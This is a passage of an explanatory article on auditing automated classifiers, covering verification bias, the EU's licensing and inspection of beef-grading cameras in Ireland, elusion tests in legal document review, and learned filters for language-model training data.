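The reviewer found far more mistakes among the rejected items, but the classifier probably made slightly more mistakes in total among the accepted ones, because it accepted nine times as many items as it rejected. Lawyers do a similar calculation when they sample documents that a search has discarded.

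These estimates fill in the table of correct and incorrect decisions from the first section.

| Decision | Good items | Bad items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Reject | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,970 | 1,030 | 10,000 |

Of the rejections, 15% are wrong, but the classifier rejects only 150 of 8,970 good items, a false rejection rate of about 1.7%. The first figure is useful for deciding whether to trust a particular rejection, and the second for estimating a submitter's risk of losing a good item. The classifier also accepts 180 of 1,030 bad items, a false acceptance rate of about 17%.

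An auditor who pooled the 400 rechecked items without weighting them would get very different results. The classifier rejected 30 of the 226 good items in the sample, which suggests a false rejection rate of 13%, and accepted 4 of the 174 bad items, which suggests a false acceptance rate of 2%. It would therefore seem to reject many good items and accept few bad ones, when it actually rejects few good items and accepts about a sixth of bad ones. Both calculations use the same reviewer judgments, so the whole difference is verification bias, which arises because rejected items were nine times as likely to be checked as accepted ones.

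The estimate of 180 false acceptances is very uncertain because it rests on four items. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, gives a 95% interval of 0.55% to 5.04% for 4 out of 200. For 9,000 accepted items, that is roughly 50 to 450 false acceptances. Even if the figures for the reject stream were exact, the false acceptance rate could be from about 5% to 35%. The same method gives roughly 100 to 210 false rejections, so the false rejection rate is probably between 1.2% and 2.3%.

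If the auditor can check more items, most of them should therefore come from the accept stream. Rechecking 1,600 accepted items and finding the same 2% bad would narrow the range to about 120 to 250. That is eight times as much work and may be worthwhile only if false acceptances do serious harm.

All of these intervals assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly calls 2% of good items bad and 5% of bad items good. If all 200 accepted items were good, this reviewer would still flag four on average, which is the number found. Rogan and Gladen's correction reduces the estimate from 180 false acceptances to zero. For the reject stream it gives (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 10.8%, so the estimate falls from 150 false rejections to about 108.

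The auditor can check whether the four flagged items are really bad by giving them to a second reviewer, mixed with other items so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones were flagged. This takes little work and should expose most false alarms if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Any bad items the first reviewer missed are still among the other 196, and finding them would require reviewing all of those again.

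## Beef-grading cameras in Ireland and the EU, 1999 to 2026

European Union rules define the correct grade of a beef carcass as the median of the grades a jury of experts gives it. To be licensed, a grading camera has to match that median closely enough. The rules set the size of the jury, the number of carcasses, the penalty for each size of mistake and the pass mark, so they amount to a complete written audit of an automated classifier. Ireland was the first EU country to approve such cameras on a commercial scale, according to a 2004 ministerial answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Irish farmers have disputed the grades on and off ever since.

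### The scale and the case for cameras

A carcass gets two marks, one for conformation (its shape and muscling) and one for fat cover. Conformation is marked on the EUROP scale, from E (excellent) through U, R and O to P (poor), and countries may add a class S above E for double-muscled cattle. Fat cover runs from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Countries may also split each class into three subclasses, written +, = and −, which gives 15 steps for each mark.

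The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1182* (2017) states the standard in short descriptions. The upper hind leg is "rounded" on a U carcass and "well-developed" on an R. In fat class 2 the muscle between the ribs is "clearly visible" from inside the chest, and in class 3 it is "still visible". These phrases leave much to the grader's judgment, and the descriptions don't cover the subclasses at all.

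Until 2004, staff of Ireland's Department of Agriculture graded carcasses by eye. Critics called this subjective and inconsistent, according to a later answer in the Oireachtas. A review of the industry in the late 1990s recommended looking into grading machines, in the hope that farmers would trust them and factories would then pay by grade instead of at a flat rate. In *Objective Beef Carcass Classification*, Allen and Finnerty (2000) thought the lack of such payments had contributed to a decline in quality, especially a growing share of overfat carcasses.

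A grading camera photographs each carcass on the slaughter line. Software measures lengths, areas, volumes, angles and colors in the image, and an equation converts the measurements into a grade. Engineers fit the equation to a large set of carcasses that experts have already graded, so the camera's standard comes from the experts rather than from the written descriptions of the grades.

The equation can also use criteria that the descriptions lack. The systems in the first Irish trials took each carcass's weight and sex from the factory's scales before predicting its grade, so two carcasses that look alike could get different grades. *Beef Carcase Classification*, from Northern Ireland's agriculture department (DAERA), explains that the fat descriptions depend partly on the inside of the chest, but the camera records only the outside, so the system has to infer the rest. The camera also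 records only one side of the carcass. Denis Naughten, an independent member of the Irish parliament, asked why in the Oireachtas' *Beef Industry* (2019), saying that fat can differ dramatically between the two sides. An owner might keep the weight criterion if it brings the grades closer to the experts', but it is harder to see why anyone would want a grade to depend on which side faced the camera.

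### The trials of 1999 and 2000

Allen and Finnerty tested three systems side by side at a slaughterhouse in County Cork. In the summer of 1999, a panel of three experienced graders from the Department graded 7,247 carcasses, using all 15 subclasses, to provide the reference grades. The manufacturers received the panel's grades for 4,278 carcasses to calibrate their equations, and the researchers used the other 2,969 to test those equations. The manufacturers then recalibrated with all the data, and a second test followed in March 2000 on 2,226 new carcasses.

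This table gives the share of carcasses that each system graded within one subclass of the panel.

| System | Conformation, 1999 | Conformation, 2000 | Fat, 1999 | Fat, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCC2 (Denmark) | 92.8% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| VIAscan (Australia) | 91.0% | 94.2% | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| VBS2000 (Germany) | 96.5% | 95.4% | 74.6% | 74.4% |

Exact matches were much rarer. In 2000 the systems matched the panel's subclass on 49% to 58% of carcasses for conformation and 30% to 35% for fat. The inside of the chest may partly explain why fat was harder, but Allen and Finnerty give another reason, that fat varied much more than conformation among these cattle.

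The second test was a fair check of whether the equations worked on different animals. The spring cattle had been fed silage indoors and were fatter, and their fat was less yellow, yet the results were about as good as before. But the researchers left out badly damaged carcasses and any that one of the systems had failed to photograph well, so a working factory could expect somewhat worse results.

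In 2000 all three systems graded well-muscled carcasses too low and poorly muscled ones too high. Of the 83 carcasses that the panel graded U, VIAscan graded only 25% as U and the rest as R. It also graded 31% of the P carcasses too high. These errors nearly cancelled out, so VIAscan showed no overall bias for conformation, but a farmer who specialized in well-muscled cattle would have lost money on most of them. The manufacturers had few well-muscled carcasses to learn from, since only 1.2% of those in the 1999 trial were in class U.

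The European Commission had meanwhile drafted criteria for approving machines. One required at least 88% of fat grades to be within one subclass of the panel's, but no system got above about 80%. Allen and Finnerty thought none of the three would be approved. They suggested, as one option, asking for the fat criterion to be lowered to "a more realistic level" for the technology of the time.

The minister's answer in the Oireachtas' *Cattle Classification System* (2000) confirmed that the machines had failed the draft standards and needed more development. The Commission would hold further trials before setting final standards. Another Oireachtas answer describes the next step as a pilot test of whether the draft standards were practicable, so the Commission was testing its standards as well as the machines.

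### The test that replaced the draft

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 1215/2003* replaced the 88% rule with a points system for scoring machines. The 2017 regulation keeps the same points, pass mark and limits.

A country that wants to authorize a machine appoints a jury of at least five licensed experts, with an odd number in total. Two are from that country, and the others are each from a different country. They work independently and anonymously, and a coordinator who isn't on the jury makes sure they never see the machine's grades. The jury and the machine grade at least 600 carcasses, and the machine must produce a grade for at least 95% of those suitable for it. The median of the jurors' grades counts as correct, and each of the machine's grades earns or loses points depending on how far it is from the median.

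| Machine's error | Conformation points | Fat points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One subclass | 6 | 9 |
| Two subclasses | −9 | 0 |
| Three subclasses | −27 | −13 |
| More than three subclasses | −48 | −30 |

The machine must score at least 60% of the maximum points for both conformation and fat. Its bias, the average of its signed errors, must be no more than 0.30 of a subclass in either direction for conformation and 0.60 for fat. A line fitted to the machine's grades plotted against the jury's must have a slope within 0.15 of 1 for conformation and within 0.30 of 1 for fat.

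Four hypothetical machines illustrate how these rules interact. Their errors are spread evenly across good and poor carcasses, so all four have a slope close to 1.

| Machine | Exact grades | Conformation score | Fat score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subclass off on every carcass, half up and half down | 0% | 60% | 90% | passes |
| One subclass too low on every carcass | 0% | 60% | 90% | fails on bias |
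| Exact on 70%, one subclass too low on 30% | 70% | 88% | 97% | passes |
| Exact on 85%, more than three subclasses off on 15%, half up and half down | 85% | 13% | 40% | fails on points |

The first machine gets a license without ever giving a correct grade, while the last grades 85% of carcasses correctly and falls far short of qualifying. For conformation, the last machine's correct grades earn an average of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points per carcass and its errors lose 0.15 × 48 = 7.2, leaving 1.3 out of 10. The points table penalizes one large error far more than many small ones. This is reasonable for a payment system, because small errors in both directions even out over a herd, while a large one can badly distort the price of an animal.

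The third machine is more worrying for farmers because all its mistakes favor the factory. Its bias of −0.30 is just within the limit. Naughten has said that two subclasses can cost a farmer €140 a head. If one subclass costs half that, farmers would lose an average of €21 per animal, and the machine would still pass with a high score.

The slope rule addresses the fault that could not be seen in VIAscan's average. A machine with a slope of 0.85, the lowest allowed for conformation, can be right on average and still grade a carcass about three-quarters of a subclass too low when that carcass is five subclasses above the average.

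For fat, the new criteria were easier in one way and harder in another. In March 2000 BCC2 matched the panel's fat grade on 35% of carcasses and was one subclass off on 45%. Those grades alone would earn 75% of the maximum under the 2003 points. An error of two subclasses scores zero, so BCC2 would have stayed above 60% unless many of its remaining errors were larger. It would probably have passed on points, although it clearly failed the draft's 88% rule. But the 88% rule put no limit on the size of the remaining errors. A machine that graded 88% of carcasses exactly and missed the rest by more than three subclasses would have met that rule but earned only 52% of the fat points.

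The easier pass mark may not explain why the machines were approved. Manufacturers had three more years to improve them, and Ireland based its approval on a new test in 2003, according to the Oireachtas' *Animal Carcase Disposal* (2005).

In 2003, anyone who wanted to modify a licensed machine had to prove that it would be more accurate than in its original test. Under the 2017 rules, the modified machine only has to meet the minimum for authorization. If the national authorities agreed, a machine that scored 90% when licensed could be modified into one that scores 65%.

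### What the jury's median can and can't settle

A median protects the result from a single bad juror. If five experts grade a carcass R−, R=, R=, R+ and U+, the median is R=, and it would still be R= if the last juror had chosen E+. No country supplies a majority of the jury, so one country's grading habits can't decide the median alone. The panels in the Irish trials lacked this second safeguard because their three graders came from one department.

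The median still includes any habit that most jurors share. The EU avoids this problem for pigs by testing grading methods against physical measurements instead of the expert opinion it uses for beef. Under the same 2017 regulation, technicians dissect a sample of at least 120 carcasses into meat, fat and bone, or use scans checked against dissection. A grading method is acceptable only if its typical error in predicting the percentage of lean meat is below 2.5 percentage points.

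Allen and Finnerty also had butchers bone out one side of about 400 of the steers in the 1999 trial and weigh the saleable meat. Conformation tracked the yield well, with saleable meat rising from 74.2% of the carcass in class P to 78.6% in class U. The panel's grades, combined with carcass weight, predicted this percentage with a typical error of 1.2 points, about the same as the cameras. For the most valuable cuts, the panel did slightly better than all three cameras. The panel's grades were therefore at least as valid as those from the machines, which were supposed to replace unreliable human judgment. Allen and Finnerty replied that an individual grader on an ordinary day could not be expected to match a careful panel, and that farmers would trust a machine more.

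The fat class was a poor guide to saleable meat. The percentage of saleable meat rose slightly, from 75.5% in the leanest class to 76.8% in the fattest, because the butchers' specification required little fat trimming. When the researchers counted only the most valuable cuts, the yield fell from 54.7% to 49.8% as fat increased. Whether the fat class measures something a factory should pay for therefore depends on how the factory uses the carcass.

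### Four in ten, or nine in ten?

The switch to machines was unpopular from the start. The Irish Examiner's *Call for beef grading staff to stay* reports that the Department planned to withdraw its 47 graders before the machines were ready, and that farmers' groups asked it to wait. The factories' trade body, Meat Industry Ireland, said they were open but working under protest, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meat industry working 'under protest'*. After the machines' first full week at many plants, a farmers' representative quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Farmers fed up with grading system* said that farmers were generally satisfied with conformation grades but thought the machines were getting fat wrong, which is consistent with the trials. By January 2005, Naughten was asking the minister about a drop in U grades. The 2000 trial had also found the cameras marking down U carcasses, but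 they had been through another test since then, so the drop doesn't prove that the fault had survived.

Denis Naughten raised the subject again in March 2019. In a speech posted on his website, he told parliament that inspectors had found machines outside the legal limit of "a mere 60% accuracy" 38 times since 2014. He took this to mean that each time, machines were grading "more than four out of every ten animals" wrongly. The minister, Michael Creed, replied that Irish results were much better than the law required. The 2018 results showed 91.8% "accuracy" for conformation and 94.8% for fat (a typing error in the second figure has been corrected).

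Both men treated the points score as the percentage of grades that were correct. A machine can score below 60% for conformation with only 7% of its grades wrong, if each wrong grade is off by more than three subclasses. It can also reach 60% with every grade wrong, as the first imaginary machine does. Whatever its score, a machine can still fall outside the limits for bias or slope.

The minister's figures don't give the share of correct grades either, but they do set a minimum for it. If a share *a* of conformation grades is exact and the rest are one subclass off, the average score per carcass is 10*a* + 6(1 − *a*), or 6 + 4*a*. A score of 9.18 then means that 79.5% of grades are exact. Larger errors lose more points, so the machine would need more exact grades to reach the same score. For fat, the formula is 9 + *a*, and a score of 9.48 requires only 48% exact grades. The machine could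 therefore get 52% of fat grades wrong by one subclass and still have a fat "accuracy" of 94.8%.

Counts from a trial of new cameras confirm that Irish officials use "accuracy" in this sense. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that the existing machine's conformation grade matched the experts' on 1,331 of 2,100 carcasses, was one subclass off on 752 and two off on 17. The points come to 1,331 × 10 + 752 × 6 − 17 × 9 = 17,669 out of a possible 21,000, or 84.1%, which is the published accuracy. The machine gave exactly the experts' grade on 63% of carcasses.

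Naughten was wrong about what 60% means but right that the threshold is lenient. Real machines score far above it, which suggests that the EU could raise it a good deal without shutting many of them down. But it couldn't raise it as far as he might have liked. He asked how many more machines would fail if the limit were above 90%, and at that level the existing machine in the camera trial would have failed for both conformation and fat.

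He had also asked whether 88% of fat grades had to be within one subclass of the panel's. The reply was that there is "no mention of 88% accuracy in the legislation". That was correct, since the figure comes from the 2000 draft.

DAERA defends the threshold by saying that 600 points out of 1,000 is harder for a machine to reach than 80% accuracy is for a human grader, who is checked only on the five main classes, but this isn't always true. A machine that is one subclass off on every carcass gets 600 points for conformation. If the carcasses are spread evenly over the subclasses, a third of these errors put the carcass in the wrong main class, so the machine would score only 67% on the check used for human graders.

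### Inspections and switch-offs

Once a machine is licensed, Department officers make unannounced visits to check whether it still meets the points threshold and the other limits. If it doesn't, the factory goes back to grading by hand and has the machine serviced. Officers then check at least another 100 carcasses before the factory can use the machine again. Figures from the Oireachtas (2021) cover 2016 to 2020, and Agriland's *How many carcass grading machines were 'turned off' in 2024?* (2024) covers later years.

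| Year | Inspections | Machines switched off | Switch-offs per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 616 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 2017 | 628 | 13 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 550 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 580 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 405 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 329 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 625 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 728 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2024 (part) | 305 | 1 | 0.3 |

The inspections include visits to factories that grade by hand, so the rate for machines is somewhat higher than the last column shows. In 2018 about three-quarters of the visits were to factories with machines. The decline is still large, and fewer inspections can't explain it, because 2023 had the most inspections. The machines may have become more reliable, and factories may also have become better at catching faults before an officer arrives. The table wouldn't include a machine that a factory had switched off itself.

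An inspection can show that a machine is grading wrongly, but not when the fault began. According to Agriland, Naughten complained that officers had no way to find this out. Each factory is inspected about 18 times a year, or roughly every 20 days. If a machine drifts out of tolerance at a random moment and nobody at the factory notices, it will grade carcasses for about ten days on average before an officer finds the fault. The Department doesn't regrade those carcasses, and by then it generally couldn't, because the factory would have cut them up. Creed said in 2019 that he had asked officials to look at using the factories' daily machine records. In Northern Ireland, factories have to check their machines' grading every day.

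A sample of 100 carcasses can also miss a small fault. Suppose a machine makes errors of the same sizes as the existing machine did in the camera trial, but enough of them are in the same direction to give a bias of 0.35, just over the limit. A random sample of 100 would show a bias within the limit about one time in six.

The reference judgment is weaker in these inspections than in the authorization test, because a Department officer takes the place of the international jury. According to an answer in the Oireachtas, the officer downloads the machine's grades to a handheld computer and then assesses the carcasses. If officers can see the machine's grade before deciding on their own, they may be inclined to agree with it when a carcass is borderline. The authorization test prevents this, and doing the same in inspections would take little effort.

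Farmers' groups want more checking. In 2025 officers made 670 inspections, down from 702 in 2024, and checked 55,569 of 1,592,861 carcasses, or about 3.5%. Michael O'Connell of the Irish Creamery Milk Suppliers' Association asked in Agriland's *ICMSA* about "the other 96-odd%" and called for full-time Department staff in every plant. A random sample's precision depends on its size, and 55,000 carcasses are plenty for estimating national accuracy, so the low percentage is a poor argument for more checking. But each factory has its own machine, which can go wrong between visits, so the time between checks matters more than the national total. Daily checks by the factory, with occasional blind rechecks by an officer, would shorten that time at a lower cost than permanent staff.

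### New cameras and old equations

In 2018 and 2019 the Department supervised a trial of a digital camera with LED lights at Slaney Foods in County Wexford. Engineers calibrated the new machine on about 2,400 carcasses. Three Department officers then graded another 2,100 that both the old and new machines had graded, according to the Oireachtas, and an independent expert from the Netherlands monitored the work. The new machine raised conformation accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2% and fat accuracy from 85.7% to 93.3%, Agriland reports. The comparison is a good one because both machines graded the same carcasses and were checked against the same officers.

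The larger improvement for conformation came from changing the equation. Irish machines still used equations from 2002, although a trial in 2013 and 2014 had produced new ones. The new equations were based on a large sample of the cattle Irish farmers were then raising, and the European Commission had approved them, according to the Oireachtas (2015). When the researchers combined the new camera with conformation equations from that trial, accuracy rose to 90.3%, and exact matches increased from 1,331 of the 2,100 carcasses on the old machine to 1,620.

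The Irish Farmers' Association objected to the new equations in *Dept Changes to Classification Favour Factories over Farmers*. It said that they would significantly reduce conformation scores and take money from farmers, and that a trial of lights and cameras had never required a change of equation. The Department said that the country's cattle had changed, the Irish Farmers Journal reported.

Both sides may have been right. If the new equations give lower grades and also match the experts more often, the old ones were probably grading too generously on average. Correcting them would make the grades more accurate but reduce farmers' income, at least until factories adjusted their prices. Comparing each machine's grades with the officers', carcass by carcass, and averaging the errors would test this. In a question posted on his website, Denis Naughten (2019) asked the minister why the Department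 hadn't published that data. Publishing it would have let farmers see whether they were losing money they had earned or had previously been overpaid because of errors in the old equations.

The Department let factories decide whether to buy the new equipment. Northern Ireland's plants, which use machines from the same manufacturer, all had upgraded cameras by June 2024. In the last quarter before the change, the seven plants in DAERA's *VIA classification data* averaged about 863 points out of 1,000 for conformation and 893 for fat. From April 2024 to March 2025, the averages were 883 and 957. Fat improved more, as in the Irish trial. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed, but the agreement with the trial makes the camera a likely cause.

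From April to June 2026, Northern Ireland's ten plants, including those that grade by hand, scored between 837 and 925 for conformation and between 850 and 965 for fat. DAERA leaves out checks it makes while a machine is switched off, so a machine that failed its recheck after a repair would not lower the published scores. It also keeps the plants anonymous and changes their order every quarter, so farmers can't use the scores to choose a plant and nobody outside DAERA can follow one machine over time.

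### Why a farmer can't appeal a machine's grade

In Ireland, farmers can appeal a grade given by a person but not one given by a machine. The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *EU Beef Carcase Classification* explains that a machine's classification is "objective", so "no appeal is possible". Machines grade about 90% of the country's cattle.

According to the Irish Farmers Journal, the appeal process for manual grades came out of talks between farmers' groups and the meat industry after protests in 2019. A farmer first asks the factory to have a second licensed grader look at the carcass. If the farmer still disagrees, a Department officer grades it afresh, and that grade replaces the earlier ones. The factory has to keep the carcass whole in the meantime.

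The machine is objective in the sense that it gives the same grade to the same image and data and has no stake in the price. But its grade is an estimate of the grade a jury would give, and in the camera trial it differed from the panel's on 37% of carcasses.

According to Agriland, Creed instead argued that EU legislation doesn't provide for an appeal against a machine. This isn't convincing on its own, because the 2017 regulation doesn't set up appeals against human graders either, and Ireland introduced them anyway. He also said, accurately, that inspections look for systematic errors rather than at individual cases. They therefore can't help a farmer with one badly graded animal.

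A better argument for refusing appeals is that when the machine errs, it is usually off by one subclass, and a single officer's opinion may be no closer to a jury's median than the machine's grade. Farmers would also appeal only the grades they thought too low. Even if the machine were unbiased, successful appeals would raise the average grade, and factories would probably respond by lowering their prices. American grain appeals reduced this problem by letting buyers appeal as well as sellers.

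The argument is much weaker for large errors, which an officer should be able to recognize. In the camera trial, 17 of the 2,100 carcasses were two subclasses off for conformation. At that rate, more than 11,000 of the roughly 1.4 million cattle that machines now grade each year would be off by as much. Some of these errors would favor the farmer, but each of the others would cost a farmer about €140 by Naughten's estimate. If appeals changed a grade only when the officer and the machine differed by at least two subclasses, they would cover these cases and leave most small disagreements alone.

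Inspectors in Northern Ireland checked 98,421 carcasses between 2014 and 2025 and found errors of four or more subclasses in 0.01% of conformation grades (about 10 carcasses) and 0.10% of fat grades (about 98). DAERA says it isn't clear why these errors happen. It offers no appeal, and the grade on the label can't be changed even if the factory agrees that it is wrong. The factory decides whether to pay any compensation.

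An officer can regrade a carcass only while it is whole. The camera's image lasts longer, and a second grader could at least check it for gross errors. But the factories own the machines and keep the images on their computers. When Naughten asked for farmers to receive the images of their own animals, the Department replied that it didn't hold the images and so could neither grant nor refuse access.

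## Learned filters for documents, web text and job applicants, from the 2000s

Many text filters learn from labelled examples, with no written description of what each label means. Beef-grading cameras also learn from examples, carcasses that experts have graded, but a farmer who doubts a grade can look up the EU's description of it.

Grossman and Cormack, who study computer-assisted document review in lawsuits, distinguish learned filters from rule-based ones. For a rule-based filter, experts write rules that imitate how a person would sort the documents. For a learned filter, an algorithm infers how to sort them from examples that people have labeled as relevant or not.

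The choice of training examples sets a learned filter's standard, and nobody has to write it down. People who object to the standard may therefore have no written rule to read or challenge. Suppose lawyers looking for evidence of price fixing train a filter on emails in which executives discuss prices. An email containing only "same place on Thursday?" will probably get a low score, although nobody decided that messages about meetings were irrelevant.

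### Sampling what the filter discarded

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company may have millions of emails to search, so its lawyers often use a classifier to discard most of them unread. The other side sees only the documents the company hands over.

Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set. The court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* defines elusion as the fraction of them that are relevant. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the null set to estimate this fraction. The plaintiffs wanted such a sample. The defendants offered instead to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. This offer was much weaker than a sample, because the plaintiffs would have had to guess at the contents of documents they had never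 seen.

Suppose a classifier discards 90,000 of 100,000 documents, and a lawyer who reads 1,500 of the discards finds 15 relevant ones. Elusion, the share of discards that are relevant, is 1%, so the classifier discarded about 900 relevant documents. Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant documents are among the 10,000 it kept.

| Relevant documents kept | Relevant documents discarded | Elusion | Recall |
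|---|---|---|---|
| 8,100 | 900 | 1% | 90% |
| 2,100 | 900 | 1% | 70% |
| 100 | 900 | 1% | 10% |

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. In the bottom row, 1% of both the kept and the discarded documents are relevant, so the classifier did no better than random selection. Low elusion may mean only that relevant documents are rare. The estimate is also rough because it rests on 15 documents. In the middle row, recall could be anywhere from about 59% to 81%.

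Lawyers like the elusion test partly because relevant documents can be rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains that when few documents are relevant, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes a lot of reading. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers have already reviewed.

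### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A January 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, requires this fuller check. Buyers of chicken had sued nearly 30 defendants for conspiring to raise prices, according to JD Supra's *What Is TAR?* The order lists Grossman as special master, an expert the court appoints to handle technical disputes. It divides the documents into three groups and sets how many to sample from each. The other numbers in this example are invented.

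| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant in the review | 8,000 | 500 | 450 | 7,200 |
| Judged irrelevant by a human reviewer | 12,000 | 500 | 25 | 600 |
| Discarded unread by the classifier | 80,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 2,000 |

Estimated recall is 7,200 / (7,200 + 600 + 2,000), or 73%. A lawyer who trusted the reviewers and sampled only the discards would calculate 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%. The weighting is the same as in the two-stream audit described earlier, with a third stream for the reviewers' rejections.

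An attorney who knows the case reads all 3,000 sampled documents in one mixed batch, without knowing which group each came from or how it was judged before. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but no recall figure is decisive by itself. The parties must also examine what the review missed, because one document that reveals something new matters more than many near-duplicates. Companies that use only human reviewers must pass a similar test, with 2,500 documents that those reviewers rejected.

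The recall estimate covers only documents left after earlier culling. A company may run keyword searches first, and the protocol assumes that the remaining collection is complete. The company also chooses the attorney who reads the sample. If that attorney shares the narrow idea of relevance behind the training examples, documents the classifier wrongly discarded won't count as misses. The company must give the other side any newly found relevant documents in the sample, unless they are privileged, but not the ones the attorney calls irrelevant, so the other side can't check those judgments.

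This helps explain why lawyers fight over the training examples. According to a legal primer quoted by Weiner and Backhouse (2019), disclosing the training documents and the company's labels for them is one of the most contentious issues in this kind of review. The chicken order let the buyers propose training examples, but a company could refuse them unless the court intervened.

### A list of banned words

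Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, which they filter to remove spam, pornography and computer code. One such collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), was filtered with a written rule that discarded every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was first compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 built with and without the rule that removes any document containing a word on a list. The rule removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the rest. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, so the rule probably acts as an unintended penalty on length.

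The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The other 69% of documents were not necessarily false rejections, since a page about politics can still be hateful.

Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate each document's dialect. The rule removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are uncertain, and removal rates alone don't show how many removals were mistakes. For more direct evidence, the researchers read a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones non-offensive or non-sexual.

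### Wikipedia, books and Reddit as the standard

OpenAI used a learned filter to choose web pages for training GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and its negative examples were random web pages.

The rebuilt filter was 91.7% accurate on new text, but this measures only how well it can tell where a text came from. A well-written page in the random sample has a negative label, so rejecting it counts as correct. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that the reference texts are unlikely to include examples of everything people consider high quality.

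Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter learned these unstated criteria from its examples, and a chatbot developer might not want the one about pronouns.

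Articles from an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher on average than those from an entirely rural one, after allowing for home values, education and school size. Doubling local home values would add 1 point. Together, the school and neighborhood features explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a poor rural school's newspaper could still score well.

The researchers then compared the filter's scores with other judgments of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, filter scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' marks, so the marks explained under 2% of the variation in filter scores. The essay question explained far more of that variation, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays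 scored lower than fan fiction. OpenAI never promised that its filter would track any of these things, but the results show that the word "quality" gives little information about what the filter keeps.

### Matching captions to images

Captions on the web often have little to do with their pictures, so many developers of image collections use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how closely a text matches an image. They discard pairs that score below a chosen threshold. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with English text but hasn't released this data, so outsiders can't inspect the examples that set the standard.

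In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues used CLIP to score 12.8 million image-caption pairs from a public collection and kept the top 30%, as the collection's developers had. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of those with English captions passed. Only 30% passed overall, so the rate for other languages must have been about 20%. Captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions mentioning other identities.

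The researchers also used face-analysis software on 11,000 images that showed a single face. The software labelled 42% more of them male than female before filtering, and 64% more after. In a separate analysis based on CLIP's own groupings, images grouped as Asian passed least often, followed by White, Latino and Black, so race didn't follow the same pattern as gender.

A low pass rate can mean that a group's captions are worse, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the rejected captions and judge whether they describe the image. There is more reason to suspect false rejections when groups differ by language, because a model trained on English may give an accurate Thai caption a low score only because it can't interpret Thai.

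### What newer quality classifiers select

A quality classifier doesn't simply keep whatever most resembles its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, explain this with a formula. If the classifier is as good as possible and trains on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary documents, its score for a document is

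score = frequency in trusted text / (frequency in trusted text + frequency in ordinary text)

Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 10% of the trusted text and 5% of the web, while logic puzzles make up 1% of the trusted text and 0.1% of the web. Encyclopedia entries score 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 0.67, and puzzles score 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or 0.91. A strict filter would keep the puzzles and discard the encyclopedia entries, although the entries are ten times as common in the trusted text.

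The researchers saw this effect in models they trained on filtered text. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on a set of school science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the trusted text. For two of the trusted collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the collection worse than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text.

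They also tested whether the classifier's score ranks text by quality. They reasoned that if one text collection is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should be better at predicting even the dirtier one. This mostly held when they dirtied text by scrambling it, but not when they ranked text by the classifier's score. They suspect the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

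Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested directly whether style affects the scores given by FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters. These filters start from a written standard. Following instructions, a large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for how educational they are. A much smaller model then learns to imitate those scores, because running the large one on the whole web would cost too much.

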